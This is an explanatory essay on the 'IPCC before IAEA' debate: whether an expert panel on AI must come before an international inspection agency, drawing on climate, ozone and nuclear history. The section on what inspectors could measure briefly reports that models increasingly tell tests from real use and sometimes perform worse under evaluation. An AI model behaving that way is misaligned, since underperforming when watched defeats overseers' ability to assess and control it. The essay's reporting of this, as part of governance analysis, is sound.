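# "IPCC before IAEA": must scientific consensus come before an international AI agency?

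## What does "IPCC before IAEA" claim, and who holds it?

"IPCC before IAEA" is shorthand for the view that governments should create an international assessment body for artificial intelligence before they create a verification agency. An assessment body is a panel of experts that reviews the research and reports what researchers know, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. A verification agency has the right to inspect, and to report whether states or companies keep agreed rules, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material.

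The view gained prominent supporters in October 2023, in the weeks before the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Earlier that year, the heads of OpenAI and the United Nations had supported an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, without asking that a scientific panel finish its work first.

### What the two institutions do

The IPCC does no research of its own. Governments nominate scientists, who read the published literature and write assessments of it. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, note that 234 scientists from 66 states wrote one recent assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers. Government representatives and scientists then go through the summary line by line until they agree on it, and every amendment has to fit the underlying scientific report. The process is slow, with a full cycle of reports taking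 six to seven years, but a government that has approved a summary cannot easily dispute it afterwards. The panel tries to be "policy-relevant" without being "policy-prescriptive", so it describes what different policies would do and leaves the choice to governments.

The IAEA, founded in 1957, works through agreements with individual states. A state that signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement declares its nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check the declaration against what they find on site. This inspecting and accounting, called "safeguards," is meant to show that nobody has diverted material to weapons. If a state breaks its agreement, the agency reports it, and the UN Security Council can then act. According to the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), 182 states have signed comprehensive safeguards agreements. In return, the agency helps them with the peaceful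 uses of nuclear technology.

An assessment body can start work once it has a budget and authors, while a verification agency needs rules to verify and states willing to let inspectors in. This difference accounts for much of the appeal of starting with the panel.

### The argument

Supporters have made their case mostly in op-eds, interviews and short proposals. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. Lawmakers do not understand what AI is, how fast it is developing or where its main risks lie.
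2. If they make rules without this understanding, the rules will be bad, or governments will fail to agree on any.
3. An independent panel of experts can supply the understanding.
4. So the panel comes first.

Premise 2 combines two worries. The first is that politicians will make bad rules. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI companies DeepMind and Inflection, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, raised this worry in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023). They warned against a "charge head first into over-regulating" by politicians who did not know what they were regulating. The second worry is that governments will not agree on a response. In their report, the United Nations' advisers held that a shared scientific and technical understanding is "necessary to trigger a commonly accepted policy response". A government could address the first worry by hiring good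 advisers of its own, but the second requires many governments to share the same understanding.

The step from premise 3 to the conclusion also needs a further assumption. Even if a panel can supply the understanding, other sources may be able to as well, and an agency might learn as it operates while the panel is still writing. Strong and weak versions of the argument differ in how much they assume at this step.

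The strong version is that governments cannot, or should not, set up an international AI agency until an assessment body has produced scientific consensus. The weak version is that an assessment body is the best first step because it is cheaper, easier to agree on, and makes later steps more likely. A verification agency that worked well before the experts agreed would be a serious problem for the strong version but would barely affect the weak one. The weak version is a prediction about politics, and evidence that panels tended to delay the later steps, or gave governments an excuse not to take them, would undermine it.

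Ho and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, come close to the weak version. In July 2023 they called expert consensus "a promising first step" towards predicting and responding to developments in AI. But the same paper described a separate organisation for standards and possibly monitoring, and did not require the panel to come first. They noted that some dangers may call for international action before they materialise. They were also unsure whether a panel could succeed, because there was so little research on the risks of advanced AI for it to review.

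Both versions depend on what the experts are supposed to agree about. "Scientific consensus" means broad agreement among qualified experts, and for AI there are at least four things it could cover:

- that a hazard exists;
- how large the hazard is, and when it will arrive;
- the level at which governments should act;
- what inspectors can measure and verify.

Agreement on one of these does not guarantee agreement on the others. Experts might all accept that AI could help someone attack a power grid and still disagree widely on how likely that is. Governments can also choose a level at which to act while the size of the hazard remains in dispute. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, described such a case in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). By then, 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute had emerged as a standard threshold for extra scrutiny.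 Regulators used computing power as a stand-in for capability because developers often discover what a system can do only after training it.

The last item on the list matters most for a verification agency. Inspectors can count chips without knowing the probability of a catastrophe, but they cannot check compliance with a rule if nobody knows how to measure what it limits. So the strong version is much more plausible as a claim about measurement than as a claim about the size of the danger.

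### Suleyman, Schmidt and the IPAIS proposal

In a Financial Times op-ed on 19 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit, Suleyman and Schmidt proposed an International Panel on AI Safety, or IPAIS. It would regularly answer factual questions about which models exist, what they can do, who is deploying them and where, and what they might be able to do in three years. The panel would do no primary research and make no policy proposals. Suleyman and Schmidt thought these limits would keep it free of the conflicts of interest that come with a more active role. The panel would also be cheap, and they expected it to be useful even before any law existed, because AI companies would have a trusted body to report to.

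Their panel differs from the IPCC in two ways. The IPCC can work from published papers, while IPAIS would also have relied on what companies chose to disclose, since businesses do much of the leading work on AI. Suleyman and Schmidt also wanted researchers to run it "rather than political appointees or diplomats", which would probably make its reports quicker and franker. But governments are committed to the IPCC's findings because they approve its summaries. Without that approval, the proposal looks sound enough as a way to inform lawmakers, but governments could still dispute the facts, so it is less clear that it would resolve disagreements between states.

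Eight days later the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published a summary of the plan signed by seven people. Besides Suleyman and Schmidt, they were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then Carnegie's president; Ian Bremmer, a political scientist; Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND; Philip Zelikow, a historian and former diplomat; and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

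*Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (2023), by Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, sets out seven design principles. The panel should draw experts from around the world, and scientists should lead it. It should focus on safety and security and leave other AI questions to other forums. It should protect companies' intellectual property so that they feel able to share detailed information. It should develop internationally recognised benchmarks for tracking progress in AI and have its own stable funding. Finally, it should "avoid acquiring regulatory or policymaking authority" and influence governments only through the respect it earns.

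Neither text mentions the IAEA or plans for an inspectorate to follow the panel. The signatories hoped that a successful IPAIS "could pave the way for further cooperation", but did not specify what kind. They also did not ask other work to wait for the panel, which Suleyman and colleagues placed alongside national safety institutes, voluntary commitments by companies and various national initiatives. That fits the weak version. The op-ed puts more emphasis on order. It says lawmakers "must first" overcome their lack of understanding, but it applies this condition to heavy regulation in general, not to an international agency in particular.

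### Hassabis's order

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, set out the explicit sequence in an interview with the Guardian that same month. Giant Freakin Robot's *AI As Dangerous As Climate Crisis?* quotes him as wanting to "start with something like the IPCC" and "build up from there". Next would come an equivalent of CERN, the European physics laboratory where many countries pool money and equipment, to research AI safety, and eventually an agency like the IAEA. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* also reports the first two steps.

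Hassabis proposes a sequence of bodies, but in these remarks he doesn't say how to decide when to start the next one. Someone who holds the strong version could read the sequence as requiring certain conditions to be met before each new body starts. But "build up from there" fits just as well with starting the second and third bodies soon after the first, whether or not the experts have agreed on much.

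Hassabis later sounded less confident about climate as a model. In a February 2025 interview with Axios, *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, he said that rules for AI have "to be international" but had no specific plan for achieving that. On climate, he said there "seems to be less cooperation", which "doesn't bode well". The IPCC has existed for decades, so a decline in climate cooperation is a problem for the view that a scientific panel will keep governments moving toward an international agency.

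### The UN's advisory body

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023 to recommend how the world should govern the technology. Its 39 members came from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, and served in a personal capacity. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024.

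Its first recommendation was a scientific panel, for which the advisers suggested 30 to 50 volunteer experts from different disciplines, serving for an initial three to five years. The panel would publish an annual survey of AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, showing where scientists agree and where more research is needed. It would also publish quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and special reports when new risks emerged. That schedule is much faster than the IPCC's, and the advisers warned against directly copying any existing panel. The General Assembly created a UN panel on AI in August 2025.

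The United Nations advisers did not recommend setting up an agency at that time. They wrote that the case for one with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far", and added that member states had little desire for an expensive new organisation. Only the first reason concerns evidence, so the second would remain even if every AI researcher agreed.

The advisers said they might change their minds if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, since governments might then need a stronger institution. Possible triggers included the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They did not include expert consensus, although somebody would have to judge whether a trigger had occurred, and the advisers thought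 the panel could commission research on that question.

They also saw that, because AI is fast and opaque, a response that begins only after a threat appears may come too late. They therefore proposed keeping scientific assessment and diplomatic talks going so that governments are not taken by surprise. They come close to the strong version in seeing shared science as "necessary", but differ from it in worrying about waiting. Their proposal also assumes that governments could build an agency quickly once the warning came, and the report offers little support for that.

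### Calls for an agency without waiting

Five months before the IPAIS proposal, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever asked for a verification agency. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), they wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful systems. Above a threshold of capability or computing power, the agency could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers meet safety standards, and restrict deployment. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold could continue without licences or audits.

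They thought AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, and that because it might threaten human existence, "we can't just be reactive". They also thought an agency might be workable, because inspectors could track computing power and energy use. Although they said how to make superintelligence safe was an open research question, they evidently did not think an agency had to wait for the answer.

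OpenAI's proposal also has a sequence. The agency would come "eventually", and OpenAI suggested that companies first adopt parts of its requirements voluntarily and that individual countries then make them compulsory. But at every step governments and companies would learn inspection by practising it, whereas Hassabis would have them begin with reports.

Guterres took up the idea in June 2023. The Australian broadcaster SBS reported that he was "favourable" to an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, though he pointed out that only member states could create one. The following month, in his *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he welcomed calls from some countries for a new UN body and named the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the IPCC as possible models. He was concerned about malicious use, and he cited warnings from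 AI's own creators of catastrophic and existential risks. He also accepted premise 1, telling the Council that governments had a "huge skills gap" on AI, but he saw this as a reason to create the new body, which would both gather expertise and administer agreed monitoring mechanisms. His immediate step was more modest: the advisory board that later recommended the panel and not the agency.

Altman raised the idea again at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026) reports that he said the world needs safeguards "urgently" and may need something like the IAEA to coordinate them. He worried that control of AI by one company or country "could lead to ruin", and expected the next few years to test societies as the technology improved. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) also reports that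 he particularly wanted the body to be able to react rapidly. A panel on the IPCC's timetable could not do that, but the IAEA is an odd model for it too, because its inspectors depend on agreements that states negotiate one at a time.

Belfield has described how such an agency could be built in stages. Governments would start by testing the most advanced models, then develop the network of national AI safety institutes and use the AI summits to draw up safeguards. Monitoring of compliance would follow, then trial inspections of data centres. States without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced chips, which would give them a reason to join. Scientific reports would inform the summits while the other work goes on, and no stage would have to wait for the experts to agree. Belfield expected the process to take years or decades.

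## Did science come before regulation in climate, ozone and nuclear policy?

Supporters of "IPCC before IAEA" take climate policy as their model. Scientists agreed that greenhouse gases were a hazard before governments signed a climate treaty, but they reached much of that agreement before the IPCC existed. Governments signed the treaty while the IPCC still could not say whether people had caused the warming already observed. They have never set up a climate inspectorate. On ozone, governments wrote the treaty first and made regular scientific assessment part of it. In nuclear policy, they founded the inspectorate first and widened its powers over the next forty years.

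### Villach, 1985

In October 1985, 89 scientists from 29 countries met in Villach, Austria, to assess how carbon dioxide and other gases were affecting the climate. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the International Council of Scientific Unions hosted the meeting. The scientists agreed that the first half of the 21st century could bring a larger rise in temperature than any in human history. They advised governments to take this into account in their energy policies and suggested considering a treaty. They attended as individuals, not as government representatives, so their recommendations did not commit any government to act.

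The American Institute of Physics history *International Cooperation* (2026) describes the Villach meeting as a turning point that left climate scientists with "a firm consensus". But Franz (1997), in *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change*, compared the meeting's findings with earlier assessments and found that the science had hardly changed. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences had expected a doubling of carbon dioxide to warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 °C, and the Villach scientists gave the same range. The meeting's background report was, if anything, less certain. It gave a range of 1.5 to 5.5 °C, and it projected a slower rise in carbon dioxide than earlier assessments had.

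The scientists' advice had changed much more. At a 1980 meeting in Villach with the same sponsors, experts had called it premature to plan the management of carbon dioxide. By 1985 they were impressed by a calculation that methane and other gases could together warm the planet about as much as carbon dioxide, which brought the equivalent of a doubling of carbon dioxide forward to about 2030. But the US National Research Council had already discussed these gases in 1983, while advising "caution not panic". Thomas Malone, an American meteorologist who had defended that advice before Congress, reversed his position at Villach and called for work on a treaty to begin. He mentioned the other gases and also the convention to protect the ozone layer, which governments had signed seven months earlier and which made a global environmental treaty seem more realistic.

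So roughly the same science supported advice to wait in 1983 and advice to act in 1985, which suggests that agreement on the size of a hazard doesn't settle what to do about it. Governments may still need that agreement before they can cooperate, though. Franz also cites the economist Richard Cooper's history of public health, in which countries argued for decades over how to control cholera and plague, and began to cooperate only in the early 1900s, once scientists agreed about the diseases. Climate scientists had reached much of that kind of agreement by 1985, without an IPCC, but governments did not yet want a treaty.

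### Six advisers and a target

In July 1986 the three sponsors set up the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, and each nominated two members. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) faults the group for having no budget, no clear mandate, and no duty to report to governments or even to its sponsors' governing bodies. Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist who belonged to the group and later became the first chairman of the IPCC, recalled that it had "no money and no muscle". One observer compared its six members to private consultants.

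One member, Gordon Goodman, raised money from a private foundation for two workshops in 1987, at Villach and at Bellagio in Italy. The scientific conclusions were much the same as in 1985, but participants added a proposal to limit warming to 0.1 °C per decade, based mainly on how fast trees and other species could adapt. Agrawala thinks they overreached, because the evidence for a single global threshold was thin and because deciding how much warming is tolerable is a value judgment.

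The workshops contributed to a conference in Toronto in June 1988, where more than 300 scientists, officials, campaigners and business people called for a 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions from 1988 levels by 2005. Franz found that science contributed very little to this number. By the workshops' estimate, the speed limit could require cuts of up to 66 per cent. Participants disagree about where the 20 per cent came from. In one account, the conference's energy group estimated that efficiency could deliver 10 per cent and cleaner sources another 10. In another, environmental groups pushed the target through. Some remember it as a compromise between 60 per cent and almost nothing.

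Campaigners used the Toronto benchmark for years, but it was not binding on any government. By 2005, according to AIP, global emissions had risen by more than a third.

### Why governments wanted a panel of their own

Agrawala shows that work toward the IPCC began before the Toronto conference, though some participants later described the panel as a result of it. Discussions began in 1986, and in mid-1987, a year before the conference, the WMO's council asked for an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess climate change. The IPCC held its first session in November 1988, five months after the conference.

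The trigger was a letter that UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, wrote after Villach to the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, urging action on climate. Tolba had just brokered the ozone convention and wanted to repeat the success. His letter went to a board of US agencies that could not agree on an answer. The Department of Energy rejected the Villach report on the grounds that government officials had not prepared it. Agrawala suspects some resentment as well, since the department had been running its own assessment and competing for the same scientists. The White House considered the evidence inconclusive and action expensive. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department liked the idea of a treaty but wanted governments to help settle the science first.

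With an intergovernmental panel, the Department of Energy got official experts, the White House got time, and the supporters of a treaty got other governments involved. The panel also kept climate out of Tolba's sole control, which some US officials wanted because he had antagonised their allies during the ozone talks.

The IPCC is intergovernmental, meaning that its members are states, which was new for a large scientific assessment. In *Origin and Design*, Skodvin attributes this choice partly to distrust of the six-member group and partly to an American wish to control any move from science to action. The United States chaired the IPCC's working group on responses to climate change and reportedly used the position to argue that further action was not urgent.

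Michael Oppenheimer, a scientist who helped organise the 1987 workshops, recalls in *How the IPCC Got Started* a letter from Bill Nitze, a State Department official. Nitze wrote that the US government had backed the IPCC partly to stop activists like Oppenheimer from controlling the agenda. Oppenheimer guesses that the Reagan administration expected scientists to argue for years. If so, it miscalculated, since the panel published its first report within two years.

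Bolin gave a better reason for including governments in the IPCC when he told a colleague that many countries, especially poorer ones, did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had taken no part. Agrawala's attendance figures suggest that membership did gradually increase their participation. Only 14 countries from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, attended the first session, but 48 were attending by 1990 and 98 by 1995.

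### Could governments have skipped the IPCC?

The first alternative Agrawala considers is a treaty straight after Villach, which he thinks was feasible on the science alone. The evidence on climate in 1985 was at least as strong as the evidence on ozone when governments signed the ozone convention that year, and probably much stronger than the evidence on acid rain when they signed the 1979 treaty. But a group of influential governments already wanted a treaty on ozone, as one had on acid rain, and no such group existed on climate. Cutting emissions would mean rebuilding the energy sector, which no government would do on the advice of scientists who represented only themselves.

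Agrawala also concludes that the six-member group could not have done the job because of its design. He puts the earliest realistic date for governments to create the IPCC just after Villach, because the experts who sat on WMO climate panels in the mid-1970s knew too little to interest politicians.

Agrawala concludes that something like the IPCC was "an evolutionary necessity". His best evidence comes from Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the treaty negotiations and said they could not have succeeded without the panel. He explained that sitting on the IPCC had taught officials about the problem and made them more ready to negotiate. Ripert had chaired an IPCC committee and Agrawala had worked for the panel, so neither was a complete outsider. Still, their account fits the attendance figures, and it is the best historical support for the weak version of the argument. In this account,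 the panel mattered less for producing a consensus than for bringing governments into it. It did this by including government officials as members, which Suleyman and Schmidt wanted to avoid in their AI panel.

### A treaty before the verdict

The IPCC completed its first report in August 1990. The panel was certain that a natural greenhouse effect existed, and it forecast that without new policies the world would be about 1 °C warmer by 2025 and 3 °C warmer before the end of the 21st century. It was much less sure what had caused the 0.3 to 0.6 °C of warming over the previous hundred years. The IPCC's *Working Group I* report of 2001 later said that in 1990 it "remained to be established" that greenhouse gases had caused any of it. In 1990 the panel did not expect to detect their effect unequivocally for another decade or more.

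The UN General Assembly opened negotiations anyway at the end of 1990, and more than 150 states signed the framework convention on climate change at Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. They promised to work towards keeping greenhouse gases below a dangerous level, without saying what that level was. The treaty has no binding targets because the United States had refused to accept them.

Governments did sign the 1992 treaty before the IPCC had attributed warming to human activity. In the preamble to the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, they say they are concerned that emissions "will result on average in an additional warming" of the Earth, which is a forecast of the kind the IPCC had made in 1990. The treaty uses "climate change" only for changes that people cause, whereas the IPCC uses the term for changes from any cause. The treaty's definition does not mean that governments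 had decided what caused the warming so far. In Article 3, they also agreed not to treat a lack of full certainty as a reason for delay.

Climate scientists treated whether to act as a separate question from how certain they were about warming. AIP describes surveys from the early 1990s in which most climate experts rated their confidence that significant warming was coming near the middle of a ten-point scale. Yet about two-thirds thought the evidence already justified some first steps as a precaution.

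The IPCC was still relevant to the treaty. One historian of the negotiations credits its 1990 report with undercutting American claims that uncertainty called for delay. The 1992 treaty is consistent with the strong version of the argument if "consensus" means agreement that a hazard exists. But governments did not wait for agreement that the harm had begun, or on how much was too much.

The IPCC reached its verdict on past warming in Madrid in November 1995. Weart's *Madrid 1995* describes how delegates argued over a single sentence until after midnight. They debated whether to refer to the "weight", the "preponderance" or, as the Saudis preferred, the "balance" of evidence, and whether the evidence should "indicate" a human influence or only "suggest" one. The first draft had called the influence "appreciable". Bolin proposed "discernible", and the exhausted delegates applauded before anyone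 could object. In the approved text, the evidence on balance suggests "a discernible human influence on global climate". An IPCC author writing that week in The Independent's *Our role in global warming* accepted this as the majority view but remained "nervous about it", because the computer models still left out so much.

### Kyoto, Paris and the missing inspectorate

Governments had already acted again in the spring of 1995, months before the Madrid sentence, when they agreed at the treaty's first conference in Berlin to negotiate binding limits for rich countries. The sentence did help afterwards. Agrawala reports that Tim Wirth, the chief American negotiator, used it to argue that it was time to stop debating the science and accept a binding treaty.

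In December 1997, rich countries agreed at Kyoto to cut their emissions to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels by around 2010, while poorer countries accepted no limits. In 2001 the IPCC concluded that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the warming of the previous fifty years, a much firmer finding than in 1995, but in March of that year President George W. Bush renounced the Kyoto Protocol. Russia later ratified it, partly in the hope of selling unused emission permits, and it took effect in February 2005 without the United States.

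The level of scientific agreement on climate change is a poor guide to what governments were willing to sign. By the Paris conference of 2015, the IPCC was at least 95 per cent confident that people were the main cause of recent warming. Nearly every government made a pledge at Paris, but each chose its own target, and the agreement does not legally oblige any of them to hit it. Over twenty years, the scientists' findings had become steadily firmer, while governments had moved from no binding targets, to binding targets for some countries, to voluntary targets for all. Paris did cover far more of the world's emissions than Kyoto, so the change was not simply a retreat.

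Compliance is checked mainly through governments' reports of their own emissions. Teams of experts review the reports and sometimes visit the country to question officials. The IPCC, an assessment body, helped make this verification possible by working with the OECD to develop standard methods for counting emissions. Agrawala considers this one of the IPCC's most useful contributions.

Kyoto also had a compliance committee with an enforcement branch. It could suspend a country from emissions trading, as it did with Greece in 2008 over faulty accounting, and it could deduct any excess emissions, plus 30 per cent, from the country's next allowance. This threat was weak because a country could leave, as Canada did while far above its limit. The Paris Agreement's compliance committee has no such penalties, and its rules require it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

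In the 38 years since governments created the IPCC, they have not created anything like the IAEA for climate. No international inspector has a right to enter a power station and check its emissions. It would be unfair to blame the panel, because reviewers can estimate most carbon dioxide emissions from records of fuel sales, so climate policy needs inspectors less than nuclear policy does. But climate policy still provides no example of an assessment body leading to a verification agency.

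### Ozone: rules first, then better science

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone. Governments signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, promising research and cooperation but no cuts in CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted.

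Under the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Scientists had not yet settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Some still suspected air currents or the solar cycle, and aircraft were collecting the decisive measurements there while the diplomats met. The results, released two weeks after the signing, pointed strongly to chlorine, and in March 1988 a large review confirmed the link between CFCs and ozone loss.

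As with climate in 1992, governments acted on a forecast, but they accepted binding limits. They also agreed to review the limits at least every four years in light of new science, and set up panels to assess it. In 1990, after the first assessments, they replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out. Scientific assessment and regulation alternated, and neither had to be finished before the other could start.

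In one sense, science came first on ozone. Experts had assessed the threat several times before the 1987 Montreal Protocol, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, called building an international scientific consensus indispensable. But those assessments were small and informal, with little government involvement, and Agrawala doubts that climate negotiators could have copied them. CFCs mattered far less to the economy than coal and oil, and by the time of the protocol the main producers had stopped resisting. Agrawala concludes that the position of powerful governments and industries explains more of the difference between the two cases than the quality of the science.

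### Nuclear energy: the inspectorate first

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA began work in 1957. No panel had first assessed whether civilian nuclear programmes could lead to weapons. The UN had set up a scientific committee on radiation in 1955, but it studied the health effects of fallout and other radiation, and it published its first report only in 1958. After Hiroshima, nobody needed a panel to establish that nuclear weapons were dangerous. The IAEA's creation is therefore stronger evidence against the need for an assessment body than against the need for agreement that a hazard exists.

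The IAEA had very little to inspect at first. Its first safeguards rules, in 1961, covered only small reactors, and only where a state had asked for inspection or accepted it as a condition of receiving help. Governments extended the rules to large reactors in 1964 and later to plants that process nuclear fuel. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from 1970, made a larger change by requiring its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material.

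Even then, inspectors concentrated on what states declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at sites next to those they had been visiting. Governments responded in 1997 with a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors more information and wider access in states that accept it. Belfield observes that the nuclear regime took decades to build. Its powers grew through political bargains and in response to the failure in Iraq, while inspectors were already at work.

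| | Order of events | What experts agreed on at the start | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Villach meeting 1985; IPCC 1988; framework convention 1992; human influence found 1995; binding limits 1997, in force 2005; Paris pledges 2015 | Emissions would probably warm the planet | Experts who review national reports; no inspectorate |
| Ozone | Framework convention 1985; binding limits 1987; cause of the hole settled 1987–88; complete phase-out agreed 1990 | CFCs would probably destroy ozone | A committee of governments that reviews national reports; no inspectorate |
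| Nuclear | IAEA 1957; first safeguards rules 1961; safeguards on all material in most states from 1970; wider access 1997 | Nuclear material could make bombs | IAEA inspectors |

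## Do the reasons for putting science first hold for AI?

Climate, ozone and nuclear policy each developed in a different order, so governments cannot decide from history alone where to begin with AI. Supporters of a scientific panel also give reasons for creating it before an agency, and some of these reasons apply to AI better than others.

### Shared facts, different interests

Governments that accept the same facts should find it easier to agree on rules. The best evidence comes from the climate treaty, whose chief negotiator thought that serving on the IPCC had made officials more ready to negotiate. But governments can agree on the facts and still want different things.

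The usual example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international organisation control all dangerous nuclear work. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to preserve American dominance. Soviet leaders already knew what the bomb could do without a scientific panel. On this account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the weapon from spreading.

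A government's position on AI can also change for reasons that have little to do with science. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, compares two American speeches at AI summits. In 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris wanted to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". In 2025 her successor, J.D. Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The change of administration explains this shift better than any new scientific finding does.

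Still, what a government wants depends partly on what it believes. If it thinks it can control a very powerful AI system, it has a reason to build one before its rivals do. If it believed that nobody could control such a system, it would see much less to gain from winning the race. There is less agreement about AI than there was about the bomb, so a panel on AI might change more minds. Boudreaux and colleagues themselves expect no broad agreement until the major powers share an understanding of what stability in AI would mean. That is a good reason to have a panel, though governments could develop this understanding while they negotiate, as they partly did on climate.

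### What would an inspector measure?

Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and test for traces of nuclear material, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI capabilities "have no equivalent". Judging what an advanced AI system can do may also require someone as capable as the system, a problem nuclear inspectors don't have.

The available tests are unreliable. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests and how they behave in use. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and in some experiments they performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere. If inspectors had to certify that a system was safe, the strong version of the argument would be right, because researchers would first have to agree on how to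 tell whether a system is safe.

But an agency could start with things that are easier to check. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet, but that access to data centres can often substitute for them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adapts a framework the IAEA uses and combines several layers of checks so that verification does not depend on one tool. Belfield proposes trial inspections in which auditors would check that nobody had tampered with monitoring features built into the chips. Nuclear safeguards also started narrowly, with small reactors.

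If inspectors start narrowly, the easy measurements may not stay useful. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train would cost about $10 million four years later, and inspectors who watched only the largest projects would miss it. Developers also improve their systems by using more computing power when a model answers a question, which a training threshold does not count. Inspectors would therefore need researchers to keep updating the measurements. They could begin before the science of AI evaluation is finished, but they could not accomplish much if it never developed.

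### Does a panel without power speed things up?

Governments should find it easier to create a panel that cannot make rules, because such a panel threatens nobody very much. Recent experience supports this, although agreement was harder than the argument suggests. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the talks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in running the panel, and richer countries fiercely opposed this. The two sides could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution. They still created the panel less than a year after the UN's advisers proposed it.

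Governments may then treat the panel as a substitute for action. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) describe how industries used calls for more research to delay rules on tobacco, acid rain, ozone and climate. They put quotations from those disputes beside a 2024 letter in which members of the US Congress opposed a Californian AI safety bill, and ask readers to guess which is which. They do not claim that everyone who asks for evidence is stalling, but they point out that such requests can go on forever because nobody can prove anything about the future.

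Their examples are calls for research, not panels, so they show that a panel might delay action, but not that panels usually do. The White House gained time by supporting the IPCC, but the panel's first report then weakened the American argument for delay. A panel would be much harder to use as an excuse if it had a deadline and negotiations were already under way when it reported.

### One panel, and pressure from both sides

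Even a willing panel may be unable to assess all of AI's risks. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School, Pouget and Dennis (2024) argue that the task is too large for any one organisation. Organisations have already begun to divide some of the work. Bengio and colleagues limited their 2026 report to risks from the most advanced systems, partly to complement the UN AI panel's broader work.

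Parallel efforts make it awkward to wait for consensus, because governments would have to decide whose consensus counts. Bommasani thinks such efforts can be harmful when the aim is consensus, since they may divide the experts. He also distinguishes summarising the evidence from forming a consensus about it. IPCC authors meet repeatedly to argue towards agreement, without voting, and use standard terms to express their uncertainty where they cannot agree. Bommasani, writing before the UN created its panel, found no established process like this for AI policy. A panel could summarise the research very well without producing the consensus that the strong version requires.

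Political pressure could distort its findings as well. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risks of AI. The participants liked the idea of a central body that would compare many independent risk models, as the IPCC does. But they noted that the IPCC's need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates, and that its reports have tended to understate the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of projections. Jackson and colleagues expect similar pressure on an AI panel, because developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the risks of their systems. A smaller, more specialised body might work better, but it could struggle to win trust or get the information it needs.

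Other critics think the IPCC exaggerates. *The IPCC Exaggerates Climate Catastrophe* (2026), an article in the conservative American outlet PJ Media, reports on a study by Galiani and colleagues covering six IPCC assessments over 33 years. The researchers found that the summaries for policymakers amplified the underlying science, and that the media did too. Both complaints could be true, since an assessment's chapters can be too cautious while its summary is more dramatic than they are.

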